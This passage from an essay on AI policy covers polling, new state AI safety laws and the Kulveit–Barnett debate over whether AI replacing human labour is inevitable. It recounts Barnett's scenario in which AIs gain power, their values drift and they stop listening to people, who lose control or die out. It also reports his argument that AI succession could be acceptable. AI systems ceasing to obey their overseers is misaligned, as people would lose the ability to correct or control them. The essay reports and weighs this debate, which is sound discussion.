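The Future of Life Institute campaigns for limits on AI, and people can endorse "safety" without considering what they would give up for it. Both polls predate the events of 2026, which may have changed opinions. Still, the majorities are so large that different wording probably wouldn't reverse them.

New state laws impose some requirements on AI developers. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It will require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety plans and report serious incidents within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation (The Paypers, *New York RAISE Act*, 2026). California has required published plans, incident reports within 15 days and protection for whistleblowers since January 2026. An Illinois law also takes effect at the start of 2027. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026),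 by the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes it as the first state law to require yearly independent audits, which begin in 2028.

These requirements make companies explain their precautions and report their failures. They don't limit how fast companies develop AI or make them prove that a model is safe before training it. As safety rules, the laws come close to what the 80% asked for, but they fall well short of what the 64% wanted. Amodei's proposals would go further by letting the government block dangerous training as well as releases.

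The public may still have influence despite that gap. Legislators may have acted because voters were worried, and disclosure rules can lead to stricter ones. But the AI companies' own employees and leaders were also calling for regulation, so it is hard to say whose preferences legislators were responding to. Gilens and Page's data showed that even very popular changes often fail.

People also express preferences when they spend money. Someone who tells a pollster that AI should slow down may also pay for an AI subscription, and the company learns about the payment more directly than about the opinion. Someone can consistently do both, because one customer's boycott would achieve almost nothing, while a law would bind every company. The same people's preferences can therefore both speed up and slow down AI development.

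### Did the argument follow the preference?

Another objection to the Mechanize essay is that the company's founders believe AI is inevitable because this belief suits them. The AI safety researcher Jan Kulveit accused them of inventing clever justifications for harmful work. He thought that people who stake their careers and fortunes on replacing human labour would try hard not to see that there was a choice.

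Kulveit supported this by citing Matthew Barnett, who had described roughly two years earlier how things might go wrong even if AIs were almost perfectly aligned. In Barnett's scenario, AIs gradually take over the work, people retire and hand them real power, the AIs' values drift, and the AIs eventually stop listening to people, who lose control or die out. Barnett called this somewhat likely and very bad, and wasn't sure what to do about it. But he thought people might use AI to see the danger coming and work out how to avoid it, which was his main reason for giving the scenario a probability below 50%. Kulveit thought Barnett had gone from seeing the outcome as bad and avoidable to seeing it as inevitable and good, and had forgotten his own argument that people might avoid it.

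Barnett replied that his views had changed, but by less than Kulveit inferred, and that the scenario was still his best guess at how AI could go wrong. He said he had chosen his words badly by not distinguishing AIs taking power by force, which he thinks is wrong, from people handing it over through legal and economic processes, which he thinks will probably be good or at least neutral. He wants to speed AI up because he expects it to produce medical advances that could save billions of lives. He considers a violent takeover possible but unlikely, and doubts that a pause would make it much less likely.

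Barnett has argued elsewhere that the usual case for delaying AI depends on a preference for the human species. He says that if AIs replaced people, civilization would continue, and the AIs might have lives as valuable as ours. He accepts that human extinction would be terrible for the people alive at the time, and that delay would be rational for anyone who thought extinction more likely than not. He thinks acceleration is the better choice for people who put the risk below about 15%, because of the prospect of longer and healthier lives. Critics replied that he had no evidence that an AI civilization would be as valuable as a human one, and he answered that they had no evidence that it would be less valuable.

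These are real reasons, and their strength doesn't depend on whether Barnett founded a company. But his distinction between force and consent answers only part of Kulveit's objection. In the scenario Barnett described earlier, people hand over power peacefully, and disaster follows later as a result. He had also thought that people could foresee this danger and avoid it, which is the part of his earlier view that conflicts most directly with inevitability. In his reply, Barnett did not explain why they no longer could.

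Kulveit's explanation of the change is harder to assess. Having a stake in a belief can distort it, and people sometimes come to like what they expect to happen, as voters did in the experiment before the 2000 election. Either effect could turn "likely and bad" into "inevitable and good", but so could two years of ordinary reflection. Another participant in the discussion thought the founders had held similar views well before they started Mechanize. If so, their beliefs may have led them to start the company.
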